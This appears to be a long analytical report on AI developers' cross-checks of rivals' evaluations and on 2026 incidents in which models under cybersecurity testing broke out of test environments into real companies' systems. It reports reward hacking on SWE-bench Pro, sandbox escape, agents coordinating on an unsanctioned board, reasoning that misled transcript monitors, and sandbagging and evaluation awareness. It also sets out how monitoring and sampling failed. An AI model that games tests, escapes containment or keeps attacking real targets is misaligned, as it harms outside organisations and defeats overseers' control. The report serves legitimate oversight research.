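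Neither audit examined whether a rival had run the test honestly or reported its score correctly. A developer could accurately report its score on a faulty benchmark. An outside group, the Center for AI Safety, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.4, mainly to make sure that its own set-up worked. The match supports OpenAI's reporting, even though many of the tasks later turned out to be broken.

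### Cursor's test of Claude Opus 4.8

Cursor came closer to checking a rival's model, and it published the results on June 25, 2026, according to the vendor blog Hyrax (2026). Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor ran Claude Opus 4.8 on all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks and had an AI agent read the transcripts without knowing which attempts had passed. The agent found that Opus 4.8 had looked up the finished fix on the web in 57% of attempts and taken it from the project's stored history in 9%. Of the successful attempts, 63% used a fix that the model had found rather than worked out.

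Cursor then deleted the stored history and blocked nearly all internet access, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the model had failed every task whose answer it had looked up, its score would have fallen to about 32%, so it could apparently solve most of them unaided. The lookups made the model seem more capable than it was, but by much less than the 63% figure suggests.

Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, did worse, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%. Publishing this made the study more credible, since Cursor could have reported only the competitor's result. An older Claude model, Opus 4.6, lost less than one point. Cursor also admits that it used copies of the test environments made before the benchmark's maintainers removed later project history.

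Anthropic's June card gives Opus 4.8 a score of 69.2%, slightly below Cursor's result in the sealed environment and about 18 points below its result in the open one. Cursor's results therefore don't show that Anthropic published an inflated score, but a competitor needs the published score as well as Cursor's two results to see this, and Jain doesn't make the comparison. Anthropic may already have blocked most of the shortcuts, or it may have used different settings.

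### The joint exercise of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's public models. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, then released separate reports on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

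OpenAI and Anthropic each used the other's public API and switched off some of the filters that would have interfered with the tests. Their access was still unequal. OpenAI could read and quote the reasoning that the Claude models wrote before answering, while Anthropic couldn't use any tests that required the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

For its largest test, Anthropic used a Claude model to invent situations from 250 short instructions and play the user. This produced about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Another Claude model scored them, usually without being told which model was being tested. The choice of instructions was fairly arbitrary, so Anthropic treated the scores as meaningful only for comparing models.

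OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as the Claude models or better on most of Anthropic's tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When their general instructions encouraged it, they helped simulated users make drugs and bombs or plan terrorist attacks, and a direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 was sometimes sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Some encouraged users who seemed to have delusions. Anthropic also used another AI auditor, which investigated each model 50 times without prepared scenarios. In these investigations, o3 did no better than the Claude models, so one test by a rival was not enough to establish which company's model was safer.

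OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In one jailbreak test, the gap with o3 disappeared once OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its AI grader. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but made up more answers.

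Both companies rightly warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic had designed its text-based harness for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts, almost certainly because the format was unfamiliar. Other tests favoured the other company's models. OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions used attacks that people had developed against OpenAI's own models, so the Claude models' good results there are less impressive than they look. Anthropic had similarly designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known weaknesses.

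The exercise did reveal things that the companies' own reports couldn't. Anthropic had already reported that Claude sometimes contacted outsiders about serious wrongdoing, and that very long conversations could drift into spiritual language. It found both behaviors in OpenAI's models too, which showed that they weren't peculiar to Claude. OpenAI considered these unusual scenarios a useful addition to its own tests. OpenAI learned less about more familiar subjects, because Anthropic's results on reasoning models agreed with its internal findings.

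The companies mainly tested each other's models with their own tests and did not try to reproduce each other's published scores, so the exercise is an indirect check on published evaluations. If a developer had reported that its model rarely helped with dangerous requests, a rival's test could cast doubt on that claim, but it couldn't show whether the developer had run its own test properly.

OpenAI's special access ended soon after the tests, in the dispute over Anthropic's terms, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, since the exercises take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. They thought releasing tests openly would help more developers. Anthropic's June 2026 card has no section on alignment tests by OpenAI, which suggests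 that testing by a rival has not become routine for its releases.

Anthropic and OpenAI still test rivals' models on their own. The cards for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 each include a comparison with other developers' models using Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits of behaviour. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was better aligned than competitors' models. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra caused unwanted outcomes in 2.4% of cases on an internal test of computer use, compared with 9.5% for Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Opus 5. OpenAI used a generic harness for all three models, although some safeguards and tools differed.

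Each company's model won on that company's own test. Both results may be accurate, since the tests measured different things and Astra didn't exist in June. But a developer can easily choose a test its model does well on, even unintentionally, because it has probably used similar tests to improve the model. In 2025, each company at least let the other choose the questions.

### Safety decisions that depend on rivals

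Developers may also need to know about rivals' evaluations because their safety rules depend on what other companies do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risk had changed. It also had to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

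To use such a clause, a developer needs evidence that the rival's model is dangerous and that its safeguards are too weak. A model report can provide evidence of danger. For example, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its framework. Evidence about safeguards is harder to get from a report. A company may describe its filters only briefly to avoid helping attackers, so a short description doesn't show that the filters are weak. The developer would have to test them or rely on someone who had.

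Anthropic filters AI engineering work in Fable 5 partly because it was concerned about speeding up developers whose models might pose similar risks to its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how serious this risk was. To explain the filters, Anthropic cited its own February 2026 Risk Report but no competitor's evaluations. The filters apply to all users, so Anthropic didn't have to judge which rivals had adequate safeguards. A rule that treated rivals differently would require that judgement, which their published scores alone couldn't support.

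## Incident reports and the checks that followed in 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI incident report, rather than a system card, prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. The report described how models under test had broken into Hugging Face. Within three days of its publication, Anthropic had found in its own records break-ins that nobody had noticed. Meta and Google later confirmed cases too, but only after journalists had learned of them.

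### From Hugging Face to Google

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a log of more than 17,000 events, but the company couldn't identify the model that had powered the agent. It considered that the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open one without restrictions. The disclosure didn't mention the possibility that an AI company had been running a test, so other developers had little reason to look at their own evaluations.

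On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent behind the Hugging Face break-in had run on OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. OpenAI had been testing the models internally on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyber capabilities, and had reduced their refusals and left off the usual filters. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also used accounts on four other services.

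Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on July 23. It found suspicious transcripts and stopped all such tests the same day, and by July 24 it had identified three incidents. On July 27 it notified Irregular, the outside evaluator whose test environments were involved, and tried to reach the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

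Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on July 30. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and the three incidents occurred in six of them. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application and then stopped. Anthropic urged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

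On August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported two more cases, both from tests by outside evaluators. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website during a test. On August 3, UK AISI told OpenAI about another test, in which models from OpenAI and another developer exceeded the permitted limits. UK AISI counted 19 such events, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol.

On August 5, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had entered a company's systems and changed them. Meta confirmed the case later that day. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026), Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular and compared the case to those at other companies. In the American public radio report *Meta AI breaches external firm during security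 testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) called the statement "very brief and vague". Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that Meta promised "a full retrospective" once it had all the facts.

OpenAI returned to the Hugging Face breach on August 26 with its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which is more than 30 pages long and includes a list of key technical events and plans for better isolation, monitoring and incident response. OpenAI also admits in the report that it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

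Google's case became public on September 18, when the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular then acknowledged that the cases at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all part of the same issue. That issue does not include the Hugging Face breach, which came from OpenAI's internal testing, or the events at UK AISI.

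Irregular also published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The post has no date, but Irregular says it waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. If the post appeared before September 18, that phrase left out Google, and readers could have wrongly concluded that no other company was involved. If it appeared later, Irregular held back its account for about seven weeks after warning its customers.

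### What prompted each check and each disclosure

Developers learned about the problems from public reports and from Irregular's private notices. The table shows what led each company to investigate its case and what happened before publication.

| Case | What led the company to look | What came before publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Its security team noticed unusual activity, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion too | Hugging Face's public announcement, five days earlier |
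| Anthropic, Irregular tests | OpenAI's public report | Its own review, with no press report |
| OpenAI, Irregular test | Irregular's private notice | Anthropic's public report, five days earlier |
| Meta, Irregular test | Probably Irregular's private notice | A press report the same day |
| Google, Irregular tests | Irregular's private notice | Questions from the Wall Street Journal |

Meta's entry is uncertain because the company didn't explain in its statement how it learned of the incident. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, so Meta probably learned of it roughly a week before the press report.

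Only Anthropic's check clearly began with a rival's public report. Anthropic says so directly, and the check started two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's earliest incident in the July report dated from April, so the evidence had been in its records for about three months. Without OpenAI's report, Anthropic might have taken much longer to look.

OpenAI's report was useful to Anthropic even though the two companies had different problems. OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated environment, while Irregular had left the internet connection open in the environments where Anthropic's models were running. Anthropic found the open connection because it searched for any sign that a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. If it had searched only for the flaw that OpenAI described, it would probably have found nothing.

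Irregular's private notices also seem to have depended on OpenAI's public report on Hugging Face, so OpenAI may have learned about its Irregular case because of its own report. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI about its case two days later. This order fits Irregular's statement that it contained the problem after working with one of its customers. *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*, a Polish report by RMF24, attributes the discovery of Google's case to a review that Irregular carried out after the Hugging Face disclosure. The two accounts are compatible, since Anthropic's notice could have started or widened that review.

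By Anthropic's account, Anthropic warned Irregular first, but later press coverage obscures this order. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes Irregular's statement that "all relevant labs were notified in late July". A reader could take this to mean that Irregular had found the problem and warned Anthropic.

A private notice can be more useful to a customer than a public report, because the evaluator can identify the affected runs. But it doesn't help developers that use other evaluators or build their own tests, though they could have the same fault. Anthropic's public appeal could reach those companies, but there is little public evidence of how many followed it. A company that searched its records and found nothing would have little reason to announce that.

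### Google's reasons for staying silent

Irregular told Google about the break-ins at the end of July. Google investigated and informed the three companies and federal authorities, but published nothing until the Wall Street Journal contacted it in September. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, Google thought public disclosure unnecessary because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the target was real. Google compared the incidents to a bug bounty, in which security researchers find weaknesses and report them to the affected organisation. It also denied that the incidents were examples of misalignment.

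The comparison with a bug bounty is weak because companies that offer bounties invite researchers to look for flaws, and the three companies had not invited Gemini to do so.

Google's main reason concerns the effect on those three companies, but other developers would want to know how a test environment failed and how a capable model behaved once it was online. They could learn this from a harmless incident as well as from a damaging one. RMF24 reports that Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, criticised Google for disclosing the incident too late and for ruling out a more serious problem too quickly.

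Google's silence probably kept little information about the test environment from its rivals, because Anthropic publicly described the fault at about the time Google learned of its own case. It kept more from them about Gemini. Google hasn't identified the model, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), although it has said the model wasn't its newest.

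Without the transcripts or the number of runs, another developer can't tell how reliably Gemini stops. A model that stopped only half the time would still stop in all three cases one time in eight. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but when Anthropic re-ran it from different points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

Google's silence also made its record look better than it was. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the only AI labs not to disclose a security lapse. A competitor that compared the companies' published incidents in August would have found several at Anthropic and OpenAI and none at Google, although Google already knew about three. Counts of published incidents therefore partly reflect how willing each company is to publish them.

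Because Google answered journalists instead of publishing a report, other developers have to rely on news stories, some of which contain mistakes about the wider events. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* wrongly includes the Hugging Face breach among the incidents involving Irregular. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) says that Claude, unlike Gemini, did not stop after realising that the targets were real companies. That was true of Claude Opus 4.7 but not of Anthropic's research model.

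### Two accounts of the same setup

Anthropic and Irregular both described the test environments, and their accounts differ in ways that matter to another developer.

| Subject | Anthropic's account | Irregular's account |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The model was in a simulation with no internet access; no limits on where it could look | The target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network |
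| Internet access | Open because of a misunderstanding between the companies | Open unintentionally, though realistic tests sometimes need it |
| Who knew | Neither company, until Anthropic's review | No date of discovery; credits work with a customer |
| Extent | Three incidents, each in a different scenario | One scenario |
| Frequency | Six of 141,006 runs | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations |

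The two descriptions of the instructions can both be true, because giving a model the target's address doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere. But they suggest different causes. Irregular emphasises that the models went to the real website without being instructed to, which makes their behaviour look like the problem. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems it could attack.

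UK AISI's test suggests that Anthropic may have been too optimistic about this. OpenAI reports that the test's instructions named the networks the models could attack and several systems they could not. The models still took actions outside the permitted range. But UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access without explaining how they were allowed to use it, and it considers this a possible cause. A developer that read both reports would have good reason to give models rules for internet use as well as a list of targets.

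Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic writes that each of its incidents came from a different one. Irregular may be referring only to the scenario that affected several customers, since most of its post is about that one. A developer that relied on Irregular's summary might check one scenario and miss the same open connection in others.

Neither account explains the misunderstanding fully enough to show who should have closed the connection, or whether the companies had agreed in writing that it should be closed. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests the old process left room for doubt. How another developer should respond depends on the cause. An automatic check before each run might have caught the error if Irregular had chosen a wrong setting. But if the companies had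 different ideas about the correct setting, each could have checked its own part and found nothing wrong.

Anthropic's report is more useful to a developer that wants to search its old records, because it describes which runs Anthropic searched and what it looked for. Its figures also show why spot checks would probably fail. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six runs, and Anthropic would have needed a sample of about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Anthropic used AI agents for the search, but they still missed a fourth incident, which the company found in August and later disclosed.

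Irregular gives more help to developers who design new tests. It normally checks that the name of a fictional company doesn't belong to a real one, but in this case the check missed an obscure website. Somebody may also register a name after the test is designed, so Irregular recommends repeating the check before every run.

Irregular also explains why ordinary security monitoring did not catch the problem. In a hacking test, most of what the model does looks like an attack, so a monitor that flags attacks will raise far too many alarms. The break-ins usually happened late in a test, often after hundreds of steps. UK AISI's experience suggests other signals can work better. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

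A developer can't tell from either document whether its own past tests were affected. Irregular doesn't name the fictional company or identify the evaluation set, probably in part to protect the owner of the real website. To find out, a customer would need a private notice or access to its own transcripts. A developer that doesn't use Irregular can apply the general lessons but can't repeat the test.

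### Tests built from other companies' incidents

Anthropic later used the incident reports to build new evaluations. A September assessment describes tests that recreate parts of incidents at Anthropic and other companies. In one, the model can complete a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted systems. Other tasks can't be completed without probing or breaking the limits of the test environment. Another test draws on parts of the Hugging Face breach.

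Claude Mythos 5 was the most willing of the tested models to attack outside parties or leave its environment. In the recreated hacking exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic considered the lower rate an improvement but was unsure how worrying a 30% rate was.

The results are hard to interpret because the tests were simulations. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently if the targets were real. Anthropic also built the tests after it knew how Mythos 5 had behaved, so a high score for that model partly confirms that the recreation worked. The rates for newer models are better evidence of whether the problem has persisted.

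This is one of the few documented cases in which a developer used a rival's published account to test its own models. Anthropic needed to know what OpenAI's models were trying to achieve, what limits OpenAI had set, and roughly how the models got past them, but it didn't need access to the models, OpenAI's harness or the original ExploitGym tasks. Routine model reports often omit this information, even when they give exact scores.

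Such a test can't check OpenAI's account of the breach, because Claude might behave differently from OpenAI's models in the same situation even if OpenAI's report is accurate. But the test helps Anthropic learn whether its own models have a similar weakness, which is probably more useful to it than confirming a rival's score.

Anthropic has added tests for these behaviours to its pre-release checks, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. It admits that its earlier audits had not revealed problems this serious. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. Other developers can now check their own tests for the same gap without first having a similar incident.

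### What incident reports reveal that model reports do not

Model reports mostly describe what a model achieved in a test. After an incident, a developer also has to explain how the test environment worked. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes results on several cybersecurity benchmarks, but it doesn't mention the open internet connection because Anthropic hadn't discovered it yet. The much shorter July report explains what the models had been told about internet access, what access they actually had, and which safeguards were off.

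Incident reports can also show that several companies depend on the same evaluator. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that one faulty environment is a problem of supplier management, while four companies separately losing control of their models would be a problem of model capability. This usefully corrects the impression that the four failures were unrelated. It also matters to competitors reading published evaluations, because results from four companies aren't fully independent evidence if one evaluator built all the tests.

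But the fault in the environment doesn't explain why the models responded differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued, and Gemini stopped, according to Google. Irregular has records from several companies' models and could probably compare them better than anyone else. It believes the shared incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, mainly because the website was easy to break into. The site's weakness is a good reason not to treat the break-in as proof of unusual hacking ability, but a weaker reason to ignore whether a model continued after those signs appeared.

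Incident reports also describe working conditions. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to return results, and it runs at least thousands of simulations across several models before a release. By Anthropic's later count, the runs involved in its incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours. Another developer can see from these figures that people couldn't have read most of the transcripts before the results were due.

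For one incident, Anthropic released the original transcript in which Mythos 5 published the harmful software, so a competitor can compare Anthropic's description with what the model wrote and did. This goes further than most model reports, but a developer can choose which transcript to release, and one run can't show how a model usually behaves. Anthropic has also given METR much wider access for an independent investigation.

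Incident reports cover only failures that someone noticed and decided to publish, which is a serious weakness in them as evidence. Anthropic reported how many runs it had searched, which gives readers some idea of how rare the incidents were. Meta and Google gave no comparable figure in their public statements. A competitor therefore can't use the reports to rank the companies by how often their models break out of tests.

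The response to an incident can also change later evaluations. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August, citing an unnamed source, that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. Irregular warns that some tests are less realistic without internet access. A model tested under this restriction might score lower than an equally capable model tested in the spring, so a competitor comparing the two results would need to know what access each model had.

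## What an honest report can miss

From at least January to July 2026, Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests without knowing that some of them had a live internet connection. During those months it published system cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5. Versions of all three models broke into outside systems through that connection, but Anthropic could not have warned readers about it in the cards.

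In its July report, Anthropic wrote that most of its cybersecurity test environments have no internet connection and that it tells the model so. The prompts in the affected tests wrongly stated that there was no connection. A system card that described those tests as sealed would have been honest but wrong. Disclosing more of the method, including the prompts, wouldn't have helped, because the prompts contained the same mistake. A competitor would have learned more from a statement of who had tested the connection, how, and when.

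Anthropic had few ways to notice the problem. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but usually had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Tests run by outside companies were the weakest point.

Readers would have seen little sign of trouble in the scores either. Mythos 5's run ended when the session timed out, so it would presumably have looked like an ordinary failure in a table of results. When Anthropic later searched its recent internal evaluations, it found several faulty environments that models had made use of, although no outside system was harmed. Readers of the system card could not tell whether any of those runs counted towards a published score.

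### How many transcripts someone would have to read

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, of which six involved a break-in. Suppose someone had read n of these runs, chosen at random. The chance of missing all six is approximately

(1 − n/141,006)⁶

The earlier figures for samples of 1,000 and 55,000 runs come from this formula.

One affected run would probably have been enough to start an investigation, but it wouldn't have revealed all three incidents. Four of the six affected runs belonged to the same incident, and the other two incidents happened in one run each. A random sample large enough to include all three would have to contain nearly all the runs.

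| Runs read | Chance of including at least one affected run | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | Almost none |
| 55,000 | 95% | 13% |
| 100,000 | Over 99% | 50% |
| 137,500 | Over 99% | 95% |

These figures assume that the reader recognises every break-in they read. A reader with a 50% chance of recognising each affected run, independently of the others, would need to read about 111,000 runs for a 95% chance of noticing at least one. If the chance of recognising each were one in three, reading all 141,006 runs would give only a 91% chance.

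Incidents are difficult to recognize because the model's own account can mislead the reader. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the systems it was attacking were simulated, and a reader who also believed the test was sealed would have had little reason to disagree. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing transcripts after a run would have missed this case because the model's reasoning misled them too. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, from an Italian website, one monitor flagged 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

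A targeted search, like the one that found Anthropic's first three incidents within a day, takes much less effort than reading records at random. But a developer has to suspect a particular fault before searching for it, and the search must cover the right records.

### Anthropic's corrections

The 141,006 runs did not include every test with an open connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) explains that the company relied on AI agents for the first search and that the agents missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling records to share with METR. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

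Someone who read all 141,006 transcripts perfectly still could not have found this case. The correction raised the number of affected runs from six to seven and moved the earliest incident from April to January. A competitor that used six in 141,006 as the rate of such break-ins would have had both numbers wrong, even though Anthropic had reported them in good faith and promised to update them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations outside cybersecurity. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that this flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

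Finding all four again is only modest evidence that the search was thorough. A search that missed 30% of serious incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, which would make them easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of failure.

The September result also didn't rule out less severe cases, and Anthropic hadn't claimed that it did. In October, Anthropic disclosed several, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the police a false tip about a murder, and Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website. Anthropic considered these cases less serious than the earlier ones.

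The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale, and that companies are legally required to report an incident only once they know about it. A smaller developer with the same fault might honestly report no incidents for years.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic also partly withdrew its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. It based this largely on the models' written reasoning. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

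To test the explanation, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output the model had received during its run, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

The gap probably overstates the model's bias, because the two situations were different. Anthropic had told the original model that it had no internet access, and nobody had asked it to judge each output. In 27% of its actions, its reasoning didn't address whether the output was simulated, but in 72% it described the output as simulated.

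Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing harmful software. When Anthropic added stronger evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays either way, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet reliably stopped it from taking the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

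Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task. It has less confidence in some of its other evidence, including measurements of the models' internal activity. It also relied on AI graders to classify many of the answers. The replays began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, which may have encouraged the model to continue.

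The revision also weakened the most reassuring part of the July report, the internal research model's decision to stop. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later, and if it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and a model that continued once might keep going indefinitely.

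Some of the July account still stands. The open connection was a necessary cause, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they did. Anthropic's critics still criticize it for the original explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list by one critic, Nathan Calvin. The list includes a letter to Congress that blamed the misconfiguration and that Anthropic later walked back.

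The change also affects what another developer would do. After reading the July report, a developer might have checked only its network settings. The September assessment gives it reason to test whether its own models ignore signs that a target is real. It could start with the transcript Anthropic has published of the Mythos 5 run and show its own model the same outputs one at a time.

### Models that recognise a test

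A report can mislead even when the environment worked and the developer described it correctly. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities, which they call sandbagging.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers its methods for measuring evaluation awareness imperfect. A model might sandbag because a person told it to, or because a low score could improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. A reader can't distinguish sandbagging from a real lack of ability from the score alone.

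Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 20% of real situations but in only 2% of the tests it recognises. It recognises 80% of tests and behaves in the rest as it would in real situations. The developer will measure a harmful rate of 5.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%). If the developer publishes every prompt and setting, a rival that repeats the test will give the model the same clues and also get about 5.6%. The matching results would show that the developer described its test accurately, but both companies would underestimate the real rate by more than two-thirds.

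The developer could try to correct for this by discarding runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test, but a model doesn't always write down what it has noticed. If the developer caught half of the recognised tests this way, the harmful rate among the remaining runs would be 8%, still far below 20%.

Publishing the full method could make the problem slightly worse, because later models may train on the published prompts and learn what such tests look like. But withholding the prompts would stop other developers from repeating the test.

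The newer models correctly called Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident simulated, but this doesn't show that they would have stopped if the targets had been real. Mythos 5 had used the same justification against real targets, so a model's claim that its targets are simulated is weak evidence of how it would behave outside a test.

Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts and running them on realistic infrastructure. It also wants arguments for safety that don't depend on tests, such as ones based on monitoring models in use. Other developers can't repeat that monitoring because only the company that runs the model has the usage records. They would have to rely on someone who has seen those records.

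### What outside investigators can find

METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in, without payment, and published its findings on August 26. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and 700 of these agents took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents wanted to understand how the test's scoring software worked. OpenAI's first account gave a simpler motive, that its models were looking for solutions to the test.

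Access to the transcripts therefore changed the explanation, as it did at Anthropic. But METR also found spoofing in 7% of the transcripts it examined, so an investigator can't assume a transcript is complete and reliable. Records from other systems, such as network logs or the victim's log of the attack, can help check the transcript.

Anthropic staff discovered the missing transcripts while preparing records for METR, so the planned outside investigation exposed an error before it had produced any findings. The two organisations then signed an initial eight-week agreement, which they can extend. It gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. METR will examine all four incidents. Its later reports on Anthropic's research and on parts of the August Risk Report are separate, so they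 neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's revised explanation.

METR's earlier reviews had not revealed the January break-in. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy and other private materials. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The record of the break-in already existed, but Anthropic didn't know what it contained. Neither project was meant to audit cybersecurity tests in another company's environment, so missing the break-in isn't evidence that METR was careless. But it shows that reviewers can inspect a company's private argument without learning about a failure the company itself has missed.

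### Embedded evaluators and Brookings's objection

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators who stay for months could see how a test changes between planning and publication. They could also ask for records that nobody had thought to include in a formal review.

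Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection in its title and asks how to ensure that evaluators' access produces useful results. An evaluator with access may still look in the wrong place. Even if the evaluator finds strong evidence, other developers may never see it.

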